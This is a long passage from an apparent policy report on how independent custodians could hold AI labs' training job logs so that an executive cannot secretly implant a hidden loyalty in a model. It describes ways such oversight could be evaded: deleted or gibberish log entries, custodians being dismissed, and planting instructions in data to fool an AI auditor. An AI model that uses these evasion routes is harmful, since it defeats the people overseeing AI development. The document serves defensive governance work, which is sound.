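Suppose a custodian holds the entry for the overnight job and, six months later, asks the lab why an engineer from another team retrained the flagship model just before its release. The executive cannot erase the entry but may be able to end the custodian's contract, withhold its fee, threaten to sue it for breach of confidence, or wait for its term to run out.

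No custodian is completely safe from removal. Companies replace auditors and change cloud suppliers, and presidents can dismiss many regulators. For this purpose, a custodian "cannot be fired" if the people it may have to investigate cannot remove it alone or in secret, and if its evidence outlasts its appointment. That depends on seven questions:

1. Who appoints the custodian?
2. Who pays it?
3. How long is its term?
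4. Who can end the term early?
5. Does the lab have to announce that the term has ended?
6. What can the custodian still read afterwards?
7. Whom may it tell about what it finds?

The outside evaluators who began working inside AI labs in late 2026 do not hold job logs, but their contracts show how labs tend to answer these questions when the labs help write the terms.

### Who appoints and pays

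In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with these companies, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Under both documents, the company still chooses its evaluators.

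Critics think the money is a problem even when it doesn't come directly from a lab. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's longer independence standard overlooks pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes similar complaints about METR, which discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

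These objections apply less to storing a log than to judging a model's safety, because a custodian has little discretion over whether entry 50,212 exists, and witnesses can check that it hasn't changed. But somebody has to decide which of 10,000 jobs a day to ask about, and a custodian that hopes to please the lab or its investors could choose the wrong ones.

The lab could pay for the whole term in advance. If ten staff cost $3 million a year, it would put $15 million into escrow at the start of a five-year term, to be released on a fixed schedule. Because the executive could not withhold payment, they could end the relationship only by openly breaching the contract.

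### How the appointment ends

Outside assessors currently have short terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a separate overnight job would be outside its scope. Apollo would miss any job the executive ordered after its team left. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

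A custodian needs a term measured in years, because a loyalty may pass through several generations of models before anyone outside the lab uses one. A renewable term creates pressure too, though less openly than the threat of dismissal. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator may write a favourable report in the hope of being invited back, and that the forum's standard cannot prevent this. A single non-renewable term of, say, six years would remove that hope, but each new custodian would have to learn the lab's habits from scratch.

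The arrangements for after the custodian's term ends matter as much as the term's length. A dismissed custodian that keeps its copy of the log still holds mostly hashes, so it or its successor would need the power to demand the data from the lab to learn what was in the overnight dataset. The contract should therefore require the lab to keep the data and checkpoints after the custodian leaves. The outgoing custodian should hand its entries to the next one, which can recompute the root and compare it with the last root that the witnesses signed.

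### Whom the custodian may tell

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and has given up any right to veto their publications. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

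Anthropic had a broader right of redaction over a METR assessment from the following month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. A job log consists almost entirely of non-public information, so under a right that broad, the executive could probably have every entry about the overnight job removed.

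Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under such a rule, a custodian would be in a much better position than an evaluator with only the conversation. If the administrator in the invented case told the custodian about an order to delete a log entry, the custodian could establish from its own copy that the job had run.

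The contract could list a few statements that reveal no research and that the custodian may always publish without approval: that the feed has stopped, that the lab has left a question unanswered for 30 days, or that the lab has ended the appointment. The custodian also needs to be able to report anything more detailed to someone who does not report to the executive. The forum's letter calls for prompt and unfiltered communication with a company's board, which works as long as the board is independent of the executive.

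### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider is a company that runs data centers and rents out the chips in them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for using these companies as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. They give providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of who uses it, verifying what customers do, and in some cases cutting off those who break the rules. Other industries already have intermediaries like this, such as banks, which have to identify their customers and keep transaction records to help prevent money laundering.

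According to Heim and colleagues, a provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. It can probably use these to work out how much computing a job consumed and whether the job was large-scale training. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to verify what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular test.

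How much a provider sees of an individual job depends on which parts of the system it operates. The following comparison is reasoned from how these services normally work:

| What the lab rents | What the provider operates | What the provider could record | What it would see of the overnight job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A managed cluster | The machines and the scheduler | Each job's submitter, times and machines | A job with a name, an owner and a start time |
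| Virtual machines | The software that divides physical machines among customers | Which virtual machines exist, their chips and their network traffic | Virtual machines that may have been running anyway |
| Bare machines | The building, power, network and some hardware controls | Electricity use, temperatures and traffic volumes | Eight machines working hard for more than five hours |

The provider has its own job log only on a managed cluster. Even there, an engineer could reserve 64 chips for a week as a single job and run several training programs inside it, and the provider would record only one job. To record each program, the provider would need the lab's agreement to run logging software inside the reservation.

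Bills are of limited use because a lab that rents 100,000 chips by the year pays the same amount whether they are busy or idle, so the overnight job would not change the invoice. Meters and network records would show the activity if the provider kept them in enough detail and for long enough.

Heim and colleagues' main case study was a Biden administration executive order under which providers were to identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after they wrote. The 2026 experiments on power draw and chip counters have since supported their view that outsiders can often recognise training. But some labs are moving towards arrangements in which a provider sees less. In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for its data centers because it was building more of its own and using more bare machines.

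### Providers that are not independent

Some labs are their own compute provider. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so its chief executive can give orders to both the people training the model and the people keeping the records. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape record-keeping by classifying its computing as internal. That rule would ensure the records exist, but the company's leadership could still reach them. If a lab owns its machines, outsiders have to receive the log and also install and seal the meters.

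Other providers have a financial interest in the labs they serve. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A provider that exposed a secret loyalty could destroy the value of its stake in the lab and lose one of its largest customers. Google also competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have good reason not to show Google a list of its experiments.

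Banks also earn money from the customers they report, and they report them because the law requires it. A legal duty to keep job records and hand them over on demand would make a provider a much more dependable custodian. Without one, the provider's duty is to its customer, and its contract will probably require confidentiality. The provider also can't see the work once the lab moves its training elsewhere.

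### What level of assurance an auditor can give

An auditor has no chips to rent out and, ideally, no stake in the lab. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What it involves | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company, mainly about particular systems | The peak of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
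| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An executive who secretly retrains a model and has the record deleted is deceiving the auditor in a way that only AAL-4 would rule out. An auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could review the lab's policies and test its models but still miss the overnight job, because the lab supplied a log without it. A continuous copy of the log held outside the lab would leave the auditor with one less thing to take on trust. It would not amount to AAL-4, because the auditor would still have to check that the log was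 complete and accurate.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They suggest giving full, unredacted reports to company executives as well as to the board, but this would need changing for a job log because it would warn the executive that the custodian had noticed the overnight job.

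Auditors who work closely with a lab's staff can lose their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, on auditors who go to staff drinks and come to see the employees as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors given a million documents get nothing done unless they can talk to people. Two teams could split the work. One would keep the log from its own offices and have no desk at the lab, while the other would visit to ask about entries the first had flagged.

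### What US financial law already requires

For decades, US securities law has dealt with the similar problem of company managers who may want to hide what their company's records reveal. Three sets of rules are particularly relevant.

The first concerns broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker-dealer that keeps its required records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or use a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, from which an examiner can recreate the original. The firm must keep most of these records for three or six years.

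Someone must also promise regulators in writing to provide the records if the firm does not. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, this had to be a third party with its own access to the system. A firm can now choose either an unaffiliated "designated third party" or a "designated executive officer" from its senior management. The second option would be useless for a job log, because senior management are the people under suspicion. Even the third-party option gives less protection than the proposal examined here, because the third party may have access only to the firm's storage and not a separate copy. If the firm destroyed that storage, the third party might have nothing to provide.

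SEC staff also warned in 2018 that a contract letting a storage company delete or withhold a firm's records over unpaid bills is inconsistent with the rule. The log custodian's contract should rule this out too, because otherwise the executive could get the log deleted by not paying the custodian.

The second set of rules has people other than the managers choose the auditor. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the firm that audits the company's accounts, and that firm reports to the committee. The committee's members are directors who may not take consulting fees from the company, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. A lab could give a similar committee sole authority to hire and dismiss the log's custodian, and a separate budget for the custodian's work.

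Federal law also specifies whom the auditor must report to if the directors do nothing. An auditor that finds a significant illegal act first informs management and the audit committee. If they fail to deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send its own report to the SEC by the next business day, whether or not it resigns. For a job log, the custodian might first question the lab's security team, then report to the committee, then report to a regulator after a fixed number of days. When the suspect is the chief executive, the custodian should skip the first step.

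The third set makes it hard to dismiss an auditor quietly. A US public company must disclose within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed. It must state whether the two had disagreed about accounting or the scope of the audit, and ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's statement. The company then files that letter publicly. A lab that dismissed its custodian could file the same kind of notice, with the number of the last entry the custodian received and the root of the log at that point. In its letter, the custodian could reveal that it had been asking about a particular job, but not what the job was.

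These rules followed misconduct by auditors. In 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, destroyed large numbers of documents about Enron as the SEC began to investigate. A custodian may side with its client even when the client's managers have no direct power over the custodian's files.

### Who could remove an auditor at Anthropic

The independence of a committee of directors depends on who elects them. At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the founder can replace directors who refuse to dismiss a custodian.

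Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public divides control between two groups and gives public shareholders almost none, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold its stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

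Suppose an audit committee at Anthropic appointed a log custodian and the chief executive, who is one of the co-founders, wanted to remove it. The chief executive could not order the committee to act. The founders could not vote out the board majority, which the trust elects, so the decision would rest with those directors and ultimately with the trustees. For a job log, this is a better starting point than founder control because removing the custodian would require the cooperation of people who have no shares to protect.

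The trust's power has no end date, but it can still be amended, so the custodian's contract should require public notice of any proposed amendment. Directors also depend on executives for much of what they know about the company, so they might accept in good faith an executive's claim that a custodian was slow, expensive or insecure. It would help to require the committee to hear from the custodian in private before dismissing it.

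### When the government is the suspect

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can compel a lab to hand over data and penalize it for a missing feed, and the lab cannot fire the regulator. Gyges considers this the difference between real regulation and Anthropic's agreement with METR, which Anthropic can end at its discretion.

But, as with classified work, the officials in charge may want a loyal model themselves. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, point out that the US executive branch can pressure labs through contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. They think a lab might slant a model without being ordered to, if it expected this to please the officials who award contracts. A regulator in the same branch of government would hold the evidence against its own superiors, and could ignore the entry for the overnight job or classify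 it.

The proposed evaluator outside the executive branch would be hard to remove if Congress placed it in the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the office's head, who serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress. Few private contracts offer comparable protection. But Congress controls the office's budget, and the office would need new legal powers and technical staff before it could hold a log.

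Dillingham and colleagues also suggest that labs might welcome independent scrutiny, because a company under pressure from officials could reply that evaluators would detect any hidden objective. A log could support that reply if the officials could not delete its entries.

### Comparing the candidates

The comparison below assumes that a lab appoints its custodian under ordinary commercial terms, except in the last column, where a new law gives a regulator the job:

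| | Compute provider | Auditor hired by management | Auditor hired by independent directors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Appointed by** | Management, when it chooses where to rent | Management | A committee of the board | The legislature or government |
| **Paid by** | The lab, as a customer | The lab | The lab, from a budget the committee sets | Taxpayers or a levy on labs |
| **Term** | The rental contract | Often months | Several years, if the committee insists | No fixed end |
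| **Ended by** | Either company | Management | The committee, or whoever elects it | Legislators, or officials who stop enforcing the law |
| **Public notice** | None | None | None, unless a contract or law requires it | Yes for a repeal, perhaps not for weak enforcement |
| **Access afterwards** | Its own usage records | Whatever the contract allows | Its copy of the log, if the contract allows | Its copy, and possibly power to demand the data |
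| **May tell** | Few people, because of customer confidentiality | The public, after redactions | The directors, and a regulator if the contract allows | Prosecutors and legislators, perhaps in secret |

The auditor hired by management does worst, since the executive controls nearly every row. An auditor hired by independent directors is probably the best single choice for a lab acting voluntarily, because companies already know how to run a committee of independent directors. A regulator is stronger against a determined chief executive but weaker against a plot that includes the government. The provider is a poor sole custodian, but it can directly record some things that the others would have to get from the lab.

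### Several custodians at once

Because the candidates fail in different ways, a lab could send its log to more than one. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of silencing any one custodian. If three custodians hold copies and their failures are independent, the chance of silencing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

The failures will not be fully independent. If there is also a 5% chance that someone, such as a head of government, can effectively pressure all three custodians at once, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Adding a fourth custodian under the same government would barely reduce it. The choice of custodians therefore matters more than the number, and at least one should answer to a different branch of government or a different country.

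They need not all hold the same thing. One workable division would be:

- **The compute provider** keeps its own records of power use, machines and, where it runs the scheduler, jobs. It does not need to see the lab's entries.
- **An auditor** that answers to independent directors receives the full log, reads it and asks the lab about odd entries.
- **A public body outside the executive branch** receives each new root and an encrypted copy of the log. It can read the copy only with a key that the auditor and a court each hold in part.

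If the executive persuaded the directors to dismiss the auditor, the public body would still have every entry, and the provider would still have evidence that eight machines were busy that night. Each custodian should receive automatic notice when another's feed stops. Giving only one custodian a readable copy limits the number of places where a foreign intelligence service could steal it.

One custodian needs to be clearly responsible for reading the log. Otherwise, three organisations with copies could each assume that another was checking for unexplained jobs, leaving the log unread.

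### Where things stood in December 2026

No US or EU measure in force in early December 2026 appears to require a lab to give an outsider a continuous copy of its training job logs. The nearest ones concern evaluators, published safety plans and documents that the company itself keeps:

| Measure | What it asks for | Who keeps the training records |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | External auditors, internal controls and a board committee | Not specified |
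| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Access and protection for evaluators inside labs | The lab, with evaluators able to read them |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | The lab |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, available to regulators on request | The lab |

The accord has the closest deadline. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company xAI agreed to four commitments, including independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that President Trump called them "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum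 internal standards for technical controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committee is the most promising part for a job log, since it could appoint and oversee the log's custodian as an audit committee does an outside accountant. But the published commitments only have the committee review compliance, and do not give it the power to appoint the auditor. The director of national intelligence chairs the government task force that agreed on the dates, so the task force's oversight is open to the objection that Dillingham and colleagues raise.

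The forum's letter is stronger on several of the seven questions. It calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. But it has no legal force, and it does not set a minimum term or require a company to announce that it has removed an evaluator.

California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to send job records anywhere. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Its implementation is still at an early stage, and Singer and colleagues think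 California will need to strengthen the organisations that carry out evaluations. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could matter to an administrator who refused to delete a log entry.

Federal legislation was at an impasse in Congress when the companies signed the accord, and Trump opposed it. State legislators have been more active. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) describes the summer's incidents with AI agents as a warning shot. A requirement that an outside party hold the log could plausibly start as an amendment to one of these state laws.

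The EU's AI Act requires records that are closer to a job log. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them, including the data and computing power they used, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but those logs cover the system's operation, not its training. In both cases the company writes the record and holds it until someone asks, so the executive would have time to prepare documentation that left out the overnight job.

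Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. It is meant to cover how evaluators get funding, what access they need and how to protect their independence. In its description of the proposal, Anthropic does not say who would hold copies of its records or what would happen to an evaluator's access if the company ended the arrangement.

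## What the log reveals and how to limit it

AI companies have commercial reasons to hide their models' architecture, training methods, data and safeguards, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A custodian with a full job log could work out something about nearly all of these:

| Part of the log | What a reader could infer |
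|---|---|
| Machine names and chip counts | The size of each cluster and which projects get most of it |
| Job names, accounts and folders | Research direction |
| Durations and end states | Which experiments the lab gave up, and how soon |
| Job sizes over several weeks | How close a model is to release |
| Code versions, settings and reward definitions | Training methods |
| Lineage and dataset hashes | Which models feed into which, and whether the lab used a public dataset |
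| Submitter and approver | Who works on what, and at what hours |

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) gives the clearest published example. It studies the job records of a project that was building a medical language model and had 800 AI chips to itself on a Japanese cluster. The researchers work for the company that runs the cluster, so they saw roughly what a compute provider would see. From mid-January to early March 2025, the project regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 machines. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 machines became more common, probably because the project was moving on to fine-tuning. Start dates and machine counts alone were enough to show this pattern. A rival with the same data about a frontier lab could guess that a release was getting closer, but with less confidence, because Konishi and colleagues already knew what the project was for.

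Failed experiments are harder to recognise. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the project's chip time, but many of them had probably served their purpose, because researchers often set a generous limit on a run's length and stop it once the model has stopped improving. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that about 40% of jobs failed in the clusters it covers, so a single failure reveals little. A rival would learn more from seeing a lab abandon a large run and never try anything like it again.

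Scheduler records also leave out a lot. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to study language-model use from 500,000 Slurm jobs, but only 903 could be recognised as running a common program for serving models. A reader would learn much more from the submission record and the lineage, but an investigator also needs those parts most.

### Who would want it

A rival lab could copy promising experiments and skip the ones that failed. A foreign intelligence service could use machine names and folder paths to plan how to steal the weights, and staff names to choose which employees to bribe. A share trader could trade on a release, or an abandoned flagship run, before it became public.

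A custodian that served several labs would be an especially attractive target, because one break-in would expose all of them. Its staff could also accidentally pass on secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. The custodian could give each lab separate keys, machines and staff, but would lose much of the saving from sharing them.

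Harm to a lab's business is the easiest harm to accept, since companies already show auditors and tax inspectors information they would hide from competitors. Some leaks would also hurt the public. Details of a lab's security could help someone steal a dangerous model, and details of its safeguards could help users get around them. Those details should be protected even from a custodian that needs to see the rest of the log.

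Employees also have an interest in privacy, since a full log would show who was working at 23:41 and whose jobs kept failing. For privacy reasons, the *OmniPilot* researchers chose not to read users' job scripts. A job log could use staff numbers instead of names, with the list matching numbers to names kept under seal. The custodian would need a commitment to that list from the start, or the executive could later reassign the overnight job's number to someone who had left.

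*Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss and Hellerstein, 2012) describes how Google obscured sensitive details before publishing a month of records from a cluster of about 11,000 machines. Outsiders could still use the records for some research. But disguising the data is not enough for an investigator, who has to connect a job to a particular engineer and dataset, so somebody must be able to recover the details.

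### Sealed entries, opened for cause

The mildest remedy is to encrypt the entries and limit when the custodian may open them:

1. The custodian creates two matching keys. It gives the lab the one that locks entries and keeps the one that opens them offline.
2. The lab's logging program encrypts each entry before sending it. The custodian adds the encrypted entry to its tree, so nobody can replace it unnoticed.
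3. The custodian opens entries only for reasons listed in its contract, such as an employee's complaint or a gap in the sequence numbers.

Encrypting 30,000 short entries a day takes almost no compute. Most of the effort goes into guarding the key and settling disputes over whether a reason for using it is good enough.

The custodian can no longer browse the log, so nobody would notice that an engineer from another team had retrained the flagship model unless something else drew attention to the night it happened. The engineer could also encrypt gibberish, and nobody would know until the custodian opened the entry. Opening 20 entries a week at random would soon expose a lab that sent gibberish routinely, but probably not one that did it only once.

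Sealed entries still have an important advantage over the stricter remedies below, because the custodian can open one without the lab's help or knowledge.

### Keys that several parties share

A single key-holder might be bribed, hacked or simply curious. The lab can reduce this risk by splitting the key, for example among the custodian, a court and the lab's independent directors, so that any two of them can open an entry but one alone cannot:

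1. Each day the logging program creates a new key, k, and a random number, a.
2. It gives the three holders the numbers k + a, k + 2a and k + 3a. In each case it keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number.
3. Two holders who agree to open that day's entries subtract one number from the other to find a, and then work out k.

With the prime 11, a key k of 7 and a random number a of 5, the holders receive 1, 6 and 0. The first two holders can together work out that a is 6 − 1 = 5, so k is 1 − 5 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that holder's number equally well. Using a new key each day lets investigators open one night's entries without opening the whole log.

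Suppose a thief has an independent 5% chance of getting each holder's number. The chance of getting two or more is about 0.7%. Requiring all three numbers would cut the chance of a successful theft to about 0.01%. But if each holder also had a 5% chance of losing its number or refusing to cooperate, requiring all three would leave the entries unreadable 14% of the time.

Splitting the key makes investigations slower and harder to keep secret, since a second party has to agree and could warn the executive. The lab's management should not hold enough shares of the key to veto its use.

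### What times and sizes give away

Encryption hides the contents of an entry but not its length or when it arrives. The custodian would still see the lab start more jobs before a release, or start few for a month because one very large run was occupying the cluster. Entry length can also reveal a job's size. If an entry uses ten characters to name each machine, the names take at least 25 kilobytes for a job on 2,500 machines and 80 bytes for the overnight job on eight machines.

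The lab could hide the number, size and timing of its entries by cutting or padding them into 2-kilobyte pieces and sending exactly 100 pieces a minute, with blanks when it had nothing to report. That is 288 megabytes a day, and a job might wait up to a minute. But the custodian would no longer know how many jobs had run. It also could not compare the entries with the power meters without opening them, and that comparison is the best way to find a missing job. For a job log, the times and machine names are probably worth revealing. A compute provider would know many of them anyway.

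### Commitments alone

The lab could keep the entries and send the custodian only a hash of each one. If the custodian later asked about an entry, the lab would produce it and the custodian would check it against the hash. Storage and computing would cost very little.

A plain hash does not hide a guessable record. Suppose an entry contains only the submitter, the account and the number of chips, and the lab has 2,000 staff, 50 accounts and 20 usual job sizes. Someone who stole the hashes could hash all 2 million possible entries and look for matches, which would take two seconds on a laptop that computes a million hashes a second. Adding the submission time to each entry would not help much, because the thief would know roughly when the hash arrived. If that left 60 possible seconds, the search would take two minutes.

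The lab therefore has to mix in a random value:

commitment = H(r, m)

where m is the entry and r is a random number of, say, 256 bits. A thief would now have to guess r as well, which is not feasible. The lab reveals r only when it opens the entry. Each entry needs its own r, or two identical entries would produce the same hash and a reader could tell that the lab had repeated itself.

Checkpoint lineage depends on the same hash appearing as one job's result and the next job's parent, so using a fresh random value each time would break the link. The lab could use plain hashes for its own private weights, since nobody can guess billions of numbers. But if the lab starts from a public model, anyone can hash the public file and recognise it in the log. In that case, the lab could choose one random value for the checkpoint and reuse it wherever that checkpoint appears.

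The lab holds the only copy of the contents, which is a more serious weakness. If the executive destroys the entry for the overnight job, or just its random value, the custodian can prove that an entry existed but not what it contained. The contract could treat a missing entry as a serious breach, but the executive might accept the penalty to keep the evidence hidden. Extending the release rule to any model with an unreadable entry in its ancestry would be more effective.

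The custodian also has to ask the lab for each entry it wants to read. That tells the executive which jobs look suspicious.

### Inspection inside the lab

Under this approach, the custodian examines the contents but does not take them away. The simplest version is a supervised reading room, where inspectors pick entries and the lab brings them the records and data. It needs staff time and a secure room but no new technology.

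Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a much more elaborate version. This 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concerns agreements between rival states. One of its example rules would have labs commit every checkpoint, and the training data behind it, to at least one independent governing body without revealing either. The checking would rely on hashing devices on the data center's cables, like those in the earlier paper by Cankaya and colleagues:

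1. The devices send the verifier only hashes, and the lab keeps the traffic itself or the means to reproduce it.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The lab must put the matching data into isolated computers inside its own building. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the lab fails outright.
3. At least three sets of computers rerun the work and check it against the agreed rules. The lab trusts one set, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the third.
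4. If all the sets agree, a very short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Cankaya does not want confidential data to leave the building even in encrypted form, which would rule out sealed entries. The draft also deals with very small leaks. The cable devices do not send their own timestamps, because someone could hide information in the last digits. A verifier's computer could also leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

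The isolated computers might fit in three server racks. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it. A lab worried about a domestic auditor could manage with much less protection than two hostile governments would need.

The room's most useful feature for investigating a suspected loyalty is that software inside it can read the data. Cankaya describes a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits. A custodian could ask whether the conversations in a dataset favour one person and learn almost nothing else. The executive's engineer might try to fool the auditor by planting instructions for it in the data.

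The custodian can take away only the answer, so if the lab later destroyed the data, nobody could examine it with better methods. The lab would also see which hashes the custodian had picked, though the custodian could hide a suspicious one among 99 chosen at random.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. Until recently, such proofs looked hopeless for large training runs. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

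In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a much cheaper method:

1. Before training, the lab commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. Separate devices hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it at random.
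4. The lab reruns that step on its own chips. It then produces a proof that the chosen numbers match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

The saving comes from proving a random sample of the arithmetic. If at least 1% of the numbers in a sampled result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will almost certainly reveal it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the costs for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights:

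| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Answering the auditor's challenges | About $326,000 |

The total is roughly 2–10% of the training budget. The challenges include 10,000 small ones and ten that each cover a complete training step. Proving a complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. The auditor could work out the model's number of layers and approximate size, but not the rest of its design.

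These are estimates for a system that does not yet exist. The researchers measured the overhead of repeatable training on a model with 7 billion weights and extrapolated. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving a full training step in the number formats AI chips use, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million weights. The design also covers only pre-training of models that use all their weights for every input. The researchers leave reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, for later.

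So the design would not cover the overnight job, and extending it to post-training might not help much, because a lab that honestly committed to the poisoned dataset would pass, as it would with replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a lab could also prove that a public classifier flags only a small share of its data. But the executive's engineer could run the same classifier beforehand and rewrite any conversation it flags.

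*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how a finished checkpoint scores on a test, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The lab commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so it cannot adjust the model to pass. The proof applies to a rounded copy of the weights. The paper estimates the proving time at 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding up measurements of the main operations on artificial data. An earlier system that did prove training needed 882 seconds for each step of an image model with 10 million weights.

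A custodian could use a zero-knowledge proof to measure how readily a secret checkpoint produces an answer that favours the executive. But the custodian would have to guess which conversation brings out the model's loyalty, which is also why questioning models mostly failed for Lamerton and Roger. The custodian would also learn only the answer to the question it asked, whereas people who read records sometimes notice things they were not looking for.

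### Different protection for different parts

A lab does not have to choose one remedy for the whole log. This division would keep the most useful checks:

| Part of the log | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times, machines and chip counts | The custodian can read them | It needs them to compare entries with the meters |
| Checkpoint hashes | The custodian can read them | It needs them to trace a model's ancestry |
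| Job names, code, settings and rewards | Sealed, with some opened at random | They reveal research methods |
| Staff names | Sealed under a split key | Only an investigation needs them |
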